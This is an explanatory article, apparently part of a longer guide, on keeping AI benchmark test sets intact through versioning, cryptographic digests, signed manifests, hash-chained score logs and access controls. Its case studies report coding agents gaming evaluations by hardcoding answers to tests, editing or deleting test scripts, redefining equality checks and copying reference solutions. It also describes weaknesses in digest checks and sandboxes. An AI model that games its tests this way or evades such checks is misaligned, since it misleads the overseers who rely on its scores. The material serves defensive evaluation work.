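1. Someone reports the error. This can be anyone, including the agent, as long as the report identifies the test and explains what is wrong. Nothing in the frozen set changes yet.
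2. People with no stake in the agent's score review the report. They should reach a view from the instructions and the test before they read the agent's argument. OpenAI's engineers worked in this order on SWE-bench Pro, and passed disagreements on for further review.
3. The owner of the frozen set prepares the repair, and a second person approves it. The owner then publishes the result under a new version number, with a note of what changed and why.
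4. The evaluator re-scores every affected candidate, including those whose developers never complained.
5. The owner keeps the old version, so that anyone can reproduce or check the earlier scores.

Published projects already do most of this. The Terminal-Bench team sorts reported problems into real ones and false alarms, and reviews the fixes in public. Some errors turn up only after a benchmark is in use. A reviewer at the data company Snorkel AI found such errors by running tasks repeatedly and in parallel. The Inspect Evals *Task Versioning* policy requires a new version number after any change that could make results incomparable, such as a change to the data, the prompt or the scoring. Another Inspect Evals guide explains how to run an old version. The first version of FrontierMath also remains available. In hills, the version identifier is a digest computed from the evaluation's files,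 so editing the evaluation changes its identifier.

Re-scoring sometimes takes little effort. The Terminal-Bench team uses three-part version numbers, and users can see from the part that changed what to do with their earlier results.

| Part that changes | What changed | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| First | What the agent works with, such as the instructions, the tools or the memory limit | Rerun: the agent attempts the tasks again |
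| Second | The grader, for example to relax a strict test or adjust a judge model | Regrade: the new grader marks the saved work |
| Third | Documentation, a pinned dependency or an unreliable reference solution | Reuse: the old scores stand |

Changing "ae" to "ad" needs only a regrade, if the evaluator kept the interpreters. Terminal-Bench has saved agents' output files since version 3.0, partly to allow regrading. Adding a missing requirement to the instructions needs a rerun, because earlier agents had no chance to follow it. The rule for pinned dependencies seems too permissive, since old scores are only safe to reuse if the pinned version behaves like the version that produced them.

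### Why the system may report but not repair

An agent that could repair the "ae" error would be deciding whether its own objection was valid. Even valid repairs would distort the score if the agent fixed only the errors that hurt it. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, ten have tests too strict to accept correct work and ten have tests too weak to reject wrong work. An agent that fails all ten strict tests and passes all ten weak ones can raise its score by investigating its failures, but not by questioning its passes. Fixing the strict tests could raise its score by up to ten points, while the ten undeserved passes would remain. Reviewers can counter this by checking tasks that agents pass as well as those they fail, and by inviting reports from people who don't benefit from a higher score.

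The same care applies when a model helps with the audit. OpenAI used its own Codex agents to examine SWE-bench Pro, on which it also scores its own models. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and outside engineers checked the work. The engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did, which makes it less likely that the agents were reporting faults that did not exist. Similarly, in hills, a coding agent may write the evaluation, but a person has to run the command that freezes it.

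### When to amend

Leaving a frozen set unchanged causes problems. Developers compared models on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it. Tests also become less useful over time as solutions spread online and into training data, and tasks that every good model solves no longer help tell models apart. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts.

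Amending the frozen set too readily also causes problems. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated only key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Rerunning everything can take a lot of compute: Claude Sonnet 5 alone used 21.6 billion tokens in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run. Providers also withdraw older models, and then nobody can rerun them. Each amendment also opens a write path through which someone, even with good intentions, can change what counts as a pass.

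The best compromise is probably to accept error reports at any time but publish corrections in occasional batches. A comparison already under way can finish on the version it started with, and the evaluator can regrade it later. Urgent errors, such as a grader that accepts anything, justify an immediate release.

Training needs a different rule, because regrading doesn't undo what a model has already learned from wrong scores. If the grader has rewarded "ae" for a week, the developer has to stop training, correct the frozen set through the same procedure, and go back to a copy of the model saved before the faulty rewards began.

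## Checking that not a byte has changed

Once the owner of the ABS tests has replaced "ae" with "ad" and published the new version, every later run should use exactly that version. To check this, the evaluator can keep a short digest of each file and compare digests before grading. This is easier than comparing each file with a master copy, which means reading two copies of everything, including environment images of many gigabytes.

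### What a digest rules out

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but with a good hash function nobody can find two that do.

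NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

A frozen set mainly needs second-preimage resistance. *Computer Security* (Jacobs and Daemen, 2017), a set of university slides, illustrates this with a contract. Alice and Bob agree on a price of 300,000 euros, print the digest of the contract, sign the printout and leave it with a notary. If Bob could write a second contract for 500,000 euros with the same digest, the printout would support either contract equally well. In an evaluation, the stored answers correspond to the contract, and the system must not be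 able to find other answers that have the recorded digest.

Cryptographers measure this resistance in bits, where *n* bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. For SHA-256, NIST puts second-preimage resistance at 256 bits minus a small deduction for long files. For a one-gigabyte file the deduction is 24 bits, which leaves 232, far more than any computer could break. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can choose both files, but at 128 bits finding one is still infeasible.

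SHA-1, a function from 1995, no longer offers that protection. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin estimated in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that a collision cost about $11,000 in rented computing. For about $45,000, an attacker could choose two different openings and compute endings that gave both files the same digest. They did this with 900 graphics processors over two months. NIST wants SHA-1 phased out by the end of 2030 and recommends the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, or SHA-3.

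These attacks don't let anyone match the digest of a file that somebody else wrote, so an old SHA-1 manifest is still useful evidence if the evaluator wrote every file in it. But if the system being judged supplies some of the files, it could prepare two versions with the same digest, a harmless one for the reviewer and another to use later. That could happen in autolab-ai's hills, where a coding agent may write the evaluation. The version identifiers in the tool's documentation come from the version-control program Git and have 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-1 digest. The practical risk is probably small, since Git has for years used a hardened form of SHA-1 that detects the known collision attacks, but there is no reason to accept it in a new system.

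### The check, step by step

1. The owner of the frozen set lists every file and computes its digest from the exact bytes.
2. The owner writes a manifest with the path, size and digest of each file, a version number, and the digest of the manifest that it replaces.
3. The owner signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can make one.
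4. The trusted side stores the public key and the manifest's own digest where the system cannot write.
5. Before grading, the grader checks the signature and version, recomputes every file's digest, and confirms that the folder contains all the listed files and no others.
6. If anything differs, the grader refuses to grade.

Suppose the ABS frozen set had only three files: the inputs, the expected answers and the comparison code. Their digests are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and the manifest that lists these digests has the digest *h*ₘ. Someone then changes "ace" to "abcdef" in the answers.

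| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest before grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₁ | Match |
| Expected answers | *h*₂ | *h*₂′ | Mismatch |
| Comparison code | *h*₃ | *h*₃ | Match |

The grader stops at the second row. If the intruder also writes *h*₂′ into the manifest, all three rows match, but the manifest's digest is no longer *h*ₘ and its signature fails. So the security of the whole set, however large, depends on protecting a 32-byte digest and a public key.

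The grader has to check the version of the tests as well as the signature. The first version, with its wrong answer "ae", still has a valid signature, so someone could put it back. Step 4 stores the digest of the current manifest as well as the key so that the grader can detect this.

*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) describes a manifest of this kind. The manifest lists the path, role, size and SHA-256 digest of every file involved in a verdict, along with the platform and all library versions. Each manifest names the previous one and includes the rule for which defects will count, so the researchers can't reword the rule after seeing the results.

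A run that the evaluator refuses to grade should count as neither a pass nor a fail, because a score from altered files doesn't measure the work. But if the evaluator drops refused runs from the average, an agent could raise its average by damaging the test files on tasks it couldn't solve. It is safer to restore the files and grade the saved candidate again. If the candidate's own code altered the files during grading, the evaluator can count the task as failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, the grader restores the tests from frozen copies before every run, and a run that alters any protected file fails every test.

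### One item among a million

For a large test set of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) items, the digests alone take up about 34 megabytes. A grader that needs one item shouldn't have to fetch and check all of them. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, avoids this.

Take four items with digests *h*₁ to *h*₄, and write ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The owner hashes the digests in pairs:

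*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The grader stores only the root. To check the third item, it needs the item and two digests, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. It computes *h*₃ from the item, combines that with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get the root. If the result equals the stored root, the item is the original, no matter who supplied it or the two digests. Passing off a different item would require a second preimage for *h*₃, *h*₃₄ or the root. Practical designs also mark items and pairs differently before hashing, so that nobody can present a pair of digests as an item.

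Each doubling of the set adds one digest to the proof. For 2²⁰ items, the proof has 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

A proof of this kind shows that an item belongs to the set, but not that the grader used every item. A run that left out the hardest items could still supply a valid proof for each of the rest. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, therefore accepted a file of results only if the dataset's digest matched and the identifiers of the answered questions were exactly those in the test set.

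### Committing to hidden answers

The developers of a system may also want evidence that the evaluator did not change the answers after seeing their submission. Publishing the answers in advance would spoil the test, so the evaluator can publish a digest of them instead and reveal the answers later. Anyone can then recompute the digest and check that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

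A plain digest of a short answer gives the answer away. There are 17,576 strings of three lowercase letters, so a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches the digest of "ace". A four-option multiple-choice answer takes at most four attempts. Even if the answer is too long to find this way, the digest still leaks information, because a system can use it to confirm a guess before submitting.

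The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the evaluator keeps secret until the end. With a salt *r* of 32 bytes, the published commitment is

*c* = H(*r* ‖ "ace").

Anyone who wants to test a guess must now also guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. When the evaluation is over, the evaluator reveals *r* and "ace", and anyone can recompute *c*. Each answer needs its own salt. If two answers shared a salt, equal answers would have equal digests, and revealing the first answer with its salt would let people test guesses at the second. Answers in a hash tree also need separate salts, because the proof for one item includes its neighbour's digest.

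Commitments need a collision-resistant hash, which rules out SHA-1, because the evaluator chooses both the salt and the answer and is the one who might cheat. If it could find two salt-and-answer pairs with the same digest, it could decide later which answer to reveal. The evaluator could also cheat without breaking the hash, by publishing commitments to several different answers and revealing only the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should publish a single commitment for each version of the test set.

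### Checking during use

Administrators were comparing digests long before AI evaluators did. In 1992, Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford at Purdue University released Tripwire, which records digests and other attributes of a computer's important files and later reports any that have changed. This practice, called file-integrity monitoring, helps administrators notice break-ins. It is less suited to grading, since a scan may come an hour after the grader has used an altered file, and it may miss a file that someone changed and then restored between two scans. Evaluators can still void a score after a late alarm, but only if someone acts on it.

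Linux can check files as it reads them, using a feature called fs-verity. It builds a hash tree over a file's blocks, which are usually 4,096 bytes each, and makes the file's contents read-only. Whenever the kernel, the core of the operating system, loads a block from disk into memory, it checks the block against the tree. If they don't match, the read fails. A four-gigabyte file has about a million blocks, but the kernel checks only those a program needs.

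fs-verity doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file and putting another in its place. The replacement can have a valid tree of its own, so the grader must also compare the file's fs-verity digest with a reference on the trusted side. A related feature, dm-verity, covers an entire read-only disk image, including file names and folders, which makes it a good fit for the environment image. It has the same requirement, because whoever can choose the root digest can choose the image. Both features also depend on the kernel, and if the system gains control of that, their checks are worthless.

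### Protecting the recorded scores

The scores need protection too, since someone who can edit the results file can change a score without touching the tests. One protection is to tie each result to the evaluation that produced it. In *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of agents, every recorded result keeps a digest of the evaluator's source code, so a later change to the scoring code can't go unnoticed.

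A hash-chained log protects the sequence of results. Let *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ be the entries in order, each with a candidate, a version of the frozen set and a score. The log stores a digest with every entry, computed from the entry and the digest before it:

*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

If someone changes the second score from fail to pass, *d*₂ no longer matches it. Replacing *d*₂ then causes a mismatch at *d*₃, and so on to the end. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way. The chain makes it harder to run an evaluation 20 times and report only the best result.

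Someone who can write to the whole log could still recompute every digest after the change. autolab-ai's hills prevents this by computing each digest with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one. It signs each score report with the same kind of digest. Anyone who can check a keyed digest can also forge one, unlike with a public-key signature, so the key must stay out of the agent's reach. hills keeps the key outside any folder in which an agent works, readable only by the account that owns it. If the agent runs under that same account, those permissions don't stop it from reading the key.

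Checking the chain doesn't show whether entries were cut off the end, because the shorter chain is still valid. To detect this kind of cut, the evaluator can regularly copy the latest digest and the number of entries to a place where the system can't write.

### How the check can fail

Digest checks often fail without any attack on the hash function. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a pipeline in which a language model judges individual steps of recorded agent runs. Software converts each record into a text file for the judge and saves its digest. Nobody in the study was trying to cheat, but the pipeline had most of the weaknesses a cheating system could use.

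A digest check can't detect a change to a file if the reference digest changes with it. In a test, the conversion failed after writing both a damaged text and a digest of that damaged text. The two matched, so the next step accepted the file. Elsewhere in the pipeline, a checker computed the expected digest from the text it was checking, so the comparison could never fail. A system that can write to the reference can produce the same effect on purpose, and one that can write to the checker can make it report a match. The fix is to record the reference before any change it has to detect, and to keep both the reference and the checker on the trusted side.

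Recording a mismatch does nothing if the grader carries on anyway. Xia and colleagues put 19 faults into the pipeline one at a time, with a small program in place of the judge to show what the judge would read. Making the pipeline stop whenever a step or a check failed caught 11 of them. Checking the files again just before use caught four more, and a new rule about the contents of the records another three. The last fault was an outdated script that never ran. The researchers wrote the faults knowing the code, so the counts don't show how common each kind is, but they do suggest that an evaluator should enforce its existing checks before adding more.

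A manifest also can't protect a file that it leaves out. The three-file example omits the settings that the test program loads when it starts, and changing them could make the program skip a test even though all three digests still match. *BOBA* protects such settings along with the tests. Extra files are as dangerous as altered ones, because a program may load them automatically. The safest fix is to start from an empty folder, copy in only the files on the manifest, and add the candidate separately, where it can't replace any of them.

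The most common timing mistake is to check a file and then open it again to use it. Suppose the grader hashes the answers file, finds that the hash matches *h*₂, and reads the file again a second later to grade against it. If someone changes the file within that second, the grader uses the wrong answers even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. When Xia and colleagues changed a file after the pipeline had approved it, the stand-in for the judge read the changed bytes.

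To close the gap, the grader reads the file once into its own memory, hashes those bytes, and uses the same bytes for the comparison. Changing the file on disk after that read has no effect. If the file is too large for this, the grader can use fs-verity or check a private copy. The bytes must also match exactly. One check in the study treated two kinds of line ending as equal before hashing, so it accepted a file whose bytes had changed.

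Even if the grader loads every file correctly, the candidate's code may change the verdict afterwards, as the interpreter could in the original ABS test. Signing the report doesn't help if the verdict is already false when the grader signs it. So the trusted side has to compute the verdict in a program the candidate can't reach, and sign it there together with the digests of the candidate and the frozen set.

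A matching digest also doesn't show that the content was right. In the same pipeline, the conversion had left out every tool call, which records the action the agent took, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged appeared blank. Every one of those files matched its digest. When one judge, Claude Opus 5, saw each run up to the step being judged, it consistently flagged only 2 of 30 wrong steps. With the tool calls restored, it flagged 20. Comparing the converted text with the original record would have revealed the problem before anyone computed a digest.

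### EvilGenie and the limits of edit detection

The EvilGenie benchmark, which first appeared in November 2025, tested how much an evaluator learns from watching for edits. The revised paper, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Each agent could edit everything in a folder that held the problem, a file for the solution, some of the tests, and the script that runs them. In nine of the problems, the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several correct answers.

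The researchers compared three ways of detecting cheating. They recorded any change to the tests or the script, including deletion. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. They also asked language models to read each solution and judge whether it was an honest attempt. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

The edit detector raised six alarms, all for Google's Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had removed a time limit from the script, which Gabor and colleagues counted as cheating. All six solutions were correct, so an evaluator who failed every solution with an altered test would have wrongly rejected them. Restoring the script and grading again would have scored them properly.

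The more damaging cheating left the tests untouched. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code submitted 11 solutions that returned stored answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem. The edit detector flagged none of them. Looking for solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one exposed six. Others passed the held-out tests too, or failed some visible tests. The same check also flagged four honest solutions as suspicious because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's solutions used shortcuts that didn't work in general but still passed every test, visible or held-out.

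The model judges did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught all the known cheating and wrongly flagged one solution. On the nine flawed problems, it missed two cases and wrongly flagged two, though most of these four errors were debatable. The confirmed cases were too few to rank the best judges. People mostly reviewed solutions that some method had flagged, so all three may have missed other cases. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges in another study did much worse when the cheating occurred in large software projects.

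The agents' cheating rates come from 2025 models that their developers have since replaced. Codex ran on GPT-5, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the problems with sound tests, stored answers appeared in 0.7% of Codex's solutions, 2.1% of Claude Code's and none of Gemini CLI's. The 2026 revision adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a different software set-up, and finds no significant overall trend over time.

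The finding about edit detection has held up better. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed cheating in 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The settings differed between models, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Much of the cheating consisted of finding the reference solution in the project's stored history. Every digest in the manifest still matches when an agent copies a solution from there.

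## Controlling who can read and write the tests

With access control, the operating system or storage service checks who is asking for a file and refuses anyone without permission. This keeps the file intact and, where necessary, secret. A digest check, by contrast, finds a change only after it has happened and can't show that someone has read the answers.

If an administrator accidentally leaves the answers writable, however, nothing looks wrong until somebody changes them. Evaluators therefore need both permissions to prevent most changes and digests to detect any that still happen.

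### Who needs which permission

Besides the system and the grader, a frozen set involves an operator, who starts evaluations and reads the results, and a maintainer, who looks after the set and publishes new versions.

| Party | Tests | Answers | Scoring code | Score records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | None (it has its own working tests) | None | Read at most | None |
| Grader | Read | Read | Read and run | Add entries, but not edit or delete them |
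| Operator | Choose a published version | None | Start a run | Read |
| Maintainer | Propose a new version, which a second person approves | Same as for tests | Same as for tests | Read |

Under these permissions, nobody can both change what counts as correct and record a score. The grader can read everything but can't write to the tests, because it handles the system's code and so is the most likely to fall under the system's control. If that happens, one verdict may be false, but the stored tests are still sound for the next run. The operator doesn't need to see "ace" to start a run, and an operator who also develops the agent has a reason to look.

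The system may be able to read the scoring code, since many benchmarks publish theirs.

In a small team, one person may be both operator and maintainer, which makes approval by a second person more important. Whoever holds both roles can use a separate account for each, and any agent they start should have access to neither account.

### Biba's rule and separation of duties

The table follows two principles that are much older than AI agents. Kenneth Biba set out the first in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the research organisation MITRE. Military computer security was then mostly about secrecy, and Biba asked instead how to stop unreliable programs from corrupting reliable data. He gave an integrity level *i* to every subject *s* (a user or running program) and every object *o* (such as a file). His strict policy includes two rules:

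*s* may modify *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

*s* may observe *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)

The rule on modifying prevents a low-integrity subject from writing to a high-integrity object. The ABS agent has low integrity and the stored answers have high integrity, so the agent can't change "ace". The rule on observing keeps reliable programs from acting on unreliable data.

Neither rule keeps the agent from reading the answers, because reading them doesn't corrupt them. An evaluator has to forbid that separately. The strict policy also makes grading impossible, because it forbids a high-integrity grader to observe a low-integrity candidate. Biba also described a looser policy that keeps the restriction on modifying but lets any subject observe any object. Under that policy, the grader must handle what it reads with care.

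*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) bases its access rules on bookkeeping, where employees change the accounts only through approved procedures. Its model gives each user permission to run particular procedures on particular data. An operator could then run the grader, which adds an entry to the score records, but couldn't edit the records directly. Someone must also certify that any procedure taking in outside data, as a grader does when it accepts candidates, will either convert the input into a valid form or reject it, whatever the input contains.

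Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties. For example, an employee who orders goods shouldn't also confirm their arrival and authorise payment, because one dishonest person could then pay for goods that never came. In their model, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. For the same reason, a maintainer who approves a new grader shouldn't use it to produce official scores.

This protection fails if the two parties work together or make the same mistakes. Having one copy of a model approve another copy's change to the tests is therefore risky. Even with separate accounts, both copies may misjudge the change in the same way.

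### Mechanisms and their limits

**Separate operating-system users.** Every file has an owner, and the kernel checks the account of any program that tries to open it. If the agent runs under its own account and only another account has access to the answers, the agent can neither read nor write them. On Unix-like systems, permission to delete or replace a file depends on its folder's permissions, so the folder needs protection too. The administrator account bypasses these checks. Programs in containers often run as administrator by default, so evaluators have to choose a weaker account explicitly.

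**Read-only mounts.** Mounting a storage volume makes its contents appear as a folder. If the evaluator mounts the volume read-only, the kernel blocks every write through that folder, even from the owner of the files. This suits tests that an agent may see but not change. A read-only mount doesn't hide the files, and a program with permission to change mounts can make it writable again. Another container could also change the files if it has the same volume mounted as writable.

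**Write-once storage.** Some storage services offer a retention lock, which prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. Amazon S3's lock has two modes. Users with a special permission can lift the lock early in governance mode, but nobody can in compliance mode, not even the account owner. Such storage suits score records and old versions of a frozen test set, since even a maintainer can't rewrite them.

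The lock protects only the stored version of a file, so anyone with permission to upload can still add a newer version under the same name. A grader that fetches the latest version will get the new one. The grader should fetch a specific version and check its digest.

**Separate credentials.** A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular account. File permissions don't help if the agent's environment contains the operator's key to the service that stores the answers, because the service can't distinguish the agent from the operator. The agent should get only the credentials its task requires, and they should expire soon. If it has to call a paid model, a small program outside its environment can hold the key and forward its requests.

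**Protected branches.** Teams often keep tests in a repository on a service such as GitHub, which can refuse changes to a chosen branch (a line of versions) until named reviewers approve them. Authors can't approve their own changes, so this implements the table's second-person rule. By default, administrators can bypass the protection, and an approval can stay valid after further edits unless the team turns on a setting to cancel it. The grader must also fetch its tests from the protected branch, because the protection doesn't cover the copy in which the agent worked.

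### Separate accounts in RecreationWorld

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines several of these mechanisms. An agent gets a running application and has to build a copy that behaves the same way. Hidden tests measure how closely the copy matches. There are 250 tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu (a version of Linux), macOS, Windows, Android and the web. An agent could avoid most of the work by finding the original source code, and could learn what earns points by finding the tests.

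On Ubuntu, the evaluation runs as follows:

1. A controlling account stores the original application and the tests in folders that no other account can open.
2. The agent runs under an unprivileged account, with a workspace, the tools it needs and read-only copies of approved input files.
3. The original application runs under a different account. The evaluators deliberately leave one connection open, through which the agent can observe the application's interface.
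4. A network filter tied to the agent's account blocks all traffic except to the machine itself and to the model that drives the agent.
5. Before the agent starts, a probe under the agent's own account checks that it can't read the protected folders and can write to the workspace. If the probe fails, the run stops.
6. When the agent finishes, the controlling account ends all its processes and freezes its work before testing.

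The probe deals with the silent mistakes mentioned earlier because it tests the permissions themselves and not just the settings that should produce them. A failed probe counts as an infrastructure failure, so it doesn't lower the agent's score.

The protection is weaker on some platforms. On Android, an agent could in principle recover the original application from the device emulator, and the evaluators don't verify that a network filter is in place. On the web, a browser has to receive a site's code to display it, so the evaluators can protect only the tests and expected results. They check for copied code afterwards and cap the score at 10% if they find it. In one web run, this check missed code that the agent had copied and transformed.

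Even on Ubuntu, file permissions don't hide everything about a program. One agent tried to read the original application and got only permission errors, but the list of running processes still revealed which web toolkit the application used. Hiding other accounts' processes from the agent would close that gap. The hint was little help here, since the agent's copy of the application passed only 3.6% of the programmatic tests and 6.3% of the visual ones.

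### A secret that arrives late

The Ubuntu set-up keeps the tests on the agent's machine and relies on user accounts to protect them. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) puts the answers in another container. Each agent has 12 or 24 hours to write a second agent that solves problems in an area such as mathematics or programming. The first agent can test the second repeatedly on a development set, but the final score comes from a separate test set.

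The answers to both sets stay in the evaluation container. In the reasoning tasks, this container runs the submitted program, marks its answers, and reports which problems the program solved and its overall accuracy. A request to score the program on the test set needs a secret that enters the agent's container only after development time ends, so the agent can't steal it before then. The evaluation container also forwards all requests to the permitted model and enforces a limit on them, so an agent can't gain an advantage by exceeding it.

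The late secret protects the test set only if none of the agent's processes are still running when the secret arrives. RecreationWorld ensures this by ending them all first. Protecting the answers from the submitted program is harder, because the program runs in the container that holds them. The boundary between containers doesn't separate the two, so something inside the evaluation container must keep the program away from the answers.

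An AI auditor reviewed each run for cheating. To test the auditor, Lu and colleagues asked models outright to attack the evaluation, but the models almost always refused. The researchers then withheld the key that the second agent needed to call its model, which made honest work very difficult. Seven of eight such runs broke the rules, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer about all eight.

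In the main experiment, the auditor flagged five of 117 runs. Lu and colleagues report that the access controls defeated all of these attempts and that none raised a test score. This is encouraging evidence for the controls, but the auditor itself was tested in only eight trials, and it could have missed a successful attack.

### One defence for each kind of access

In a March 2026 experiment, Atinafu and Cohen turned off protections to see what would happen without them, which neither benchmark did. They used three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small photographs, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents ran on TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, both small models even when new.

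They compared four access regimes: an open regime with no defences, each of the two defences described earlier on its own, and both together. The table gives the results of the scripted attacks, with 120 runs for each combination of regime and model.

| Access regime | Runs with successful tampering | Runs with successful leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
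| Held-out data denied | 100% | 0% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both models. Atinafu and Cohen give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 3% for zero successes in 120 runs. That interval applies only to repeated runs of their own scripts, so it can't be used to estimate how well the defences would work against a different attack.

The names of the regimes suggest stricter controls than the experiment had. "Locking" the evaluator meant only that scoring used the clean outside copy, and the agent could still edit its own. A check inside the running program blocked reads, but Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that it can miss files opened by other programs the running program starts. File permissions on a separate account would block those reads too, because the kernel enforces them on every program.

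Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that made no edits, again 120 times per regime and model. Their detectors never flagged it for cheating, but in the open regime its reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 runs with TinyLlama and 4 with Qwen. Treating every difference as cheating would have wrongly flagged these runs. The researchers label such differences inconclusive and require direct evidence, such as an altered evaluator, before calling something tampering.

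The two defences together added about 2% to the median running time in these control runs. With agents that edited code freely, regimes with a locked evaluator took 25% to 31% longer than the open regime, while denying reads alone added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger slowdown to repeated evaluations and extra checks. The 2% figure probably underestimates the slowdown in real work, since the control changed nothing, and the higher figures come from one implementation on small tasks. Even a 31% slowdown may be acceptable if the alternative is a score that nobody can trust.

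### A tampering rate of exactly one half

Atinafu and Cohen also tested what they call natural agents, which were prompted to improve the score with no mention of tampering. These agents tried to tamper in half of all runs. They succeeded in half of all runs when the evaluator was editable and in none when it was locked. The logs recorded no attempts at leakage. CAISI found a tampering rate of at most 1.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The rate here is far higher, and would be alarming if models generally behaved this way.

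The experiment ran two kinds of natural agent, "naive" and "instruction", 120 times each per regime and model. If one kind always tampered and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly 50%. Atinafu and Cohen report only the combined rate, so their paper doesn't show whether this happened, but chance is an unlikely alternative. If each run were a fair coin toss, a group of 240 runs would split evenly only about 5% of the time. The reported rate may be rounded, but even a rate that rounds to 50% would occur only about 15% of the time. The probability of this happening in all four groups where tampering could succeed (two models, each under two regimes) is less than 0.1%.

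The choice of task alone can't explain the result. There were three tasks with equal numbers of runs, so if agents always tampered on some tasks and never on others, the rate would be a third or two thirds. One kind of agent could have tampered on two tasks and the other kind on the remaining one. But a difference between the two agents is the simplest explanation, and it also explains why two quite different models had the same rate.

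If that explanation is right, the 50% reflects how many runs Atinafu and Cohen gave to each agent. With three times as many runs of the tampering kind, they would have found 75%. Separate counts for the two kinds would settle this, and someone may be able to produce them from the published code and run records. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that locking the evaluator works, but a poor basis for estimating how often models tamper. The experiment also found no leakage attempts, though its logging could miss some reads.

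### Read-only tests and hidden tests

Larger models behave less uniformly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. One version changes a single expected value, and the other adds a check that conflicts with an existing one. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is evidence of cheating. The main set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. Agents were told in the prompt not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

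Zhong and colleagues compared giving models full access to the tests with making the tests read-only or hiding them. For the read-only tests, they undid any changes before scoring, much as SWE-bench Verified does. With full access, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with conflicting checks. All the results are for 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced.

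How much read-only tests help depends on how a model cheats. On the tasks with conflicting checks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests, so read-only access was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their solutions contained special cases for particular tests, some counted earlier calls so that the same input could give different results, and others redefined equality for their output so that a comparison would accept it. Write protection on the test files can't prevent this last method, because the grader lets the candidate's code take part in the comparison. The grader can prevent it by comparing plain data outside the candidate's reach.

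Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. This may be partly because an agent that can't see the tests can't tell that they contradict the instructions, so it has little reason to cheat. An agent that expected to fail for another reason might behave differently.

Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Programmers learn a good deal from tests about what software should do, and giving agents read-only access restored the lost performance. A similar effect appears in computer design. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 design problems, such as choosing what a processor should keep in its fast memory, and an isolated program measured the designs in a simulator. All four agents matched or beat the reference designs on average when they got repeated feedback from the simulator, but only GPT-5.5 did so without a simulator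 to run before submission.

Wang and colleagues removed that support to find out whether agents can judge a design before measuring it. Hiding tests only for security changes what the evaluation measures in much the same way, so scores from before and after are no longer comparable. Giving the agent working tests and the grader separate judging tests, as described earlier, keeps most of the useful information available. The agent can still write special cases for the tests it sees, but they won't help it pass the grader's tests.

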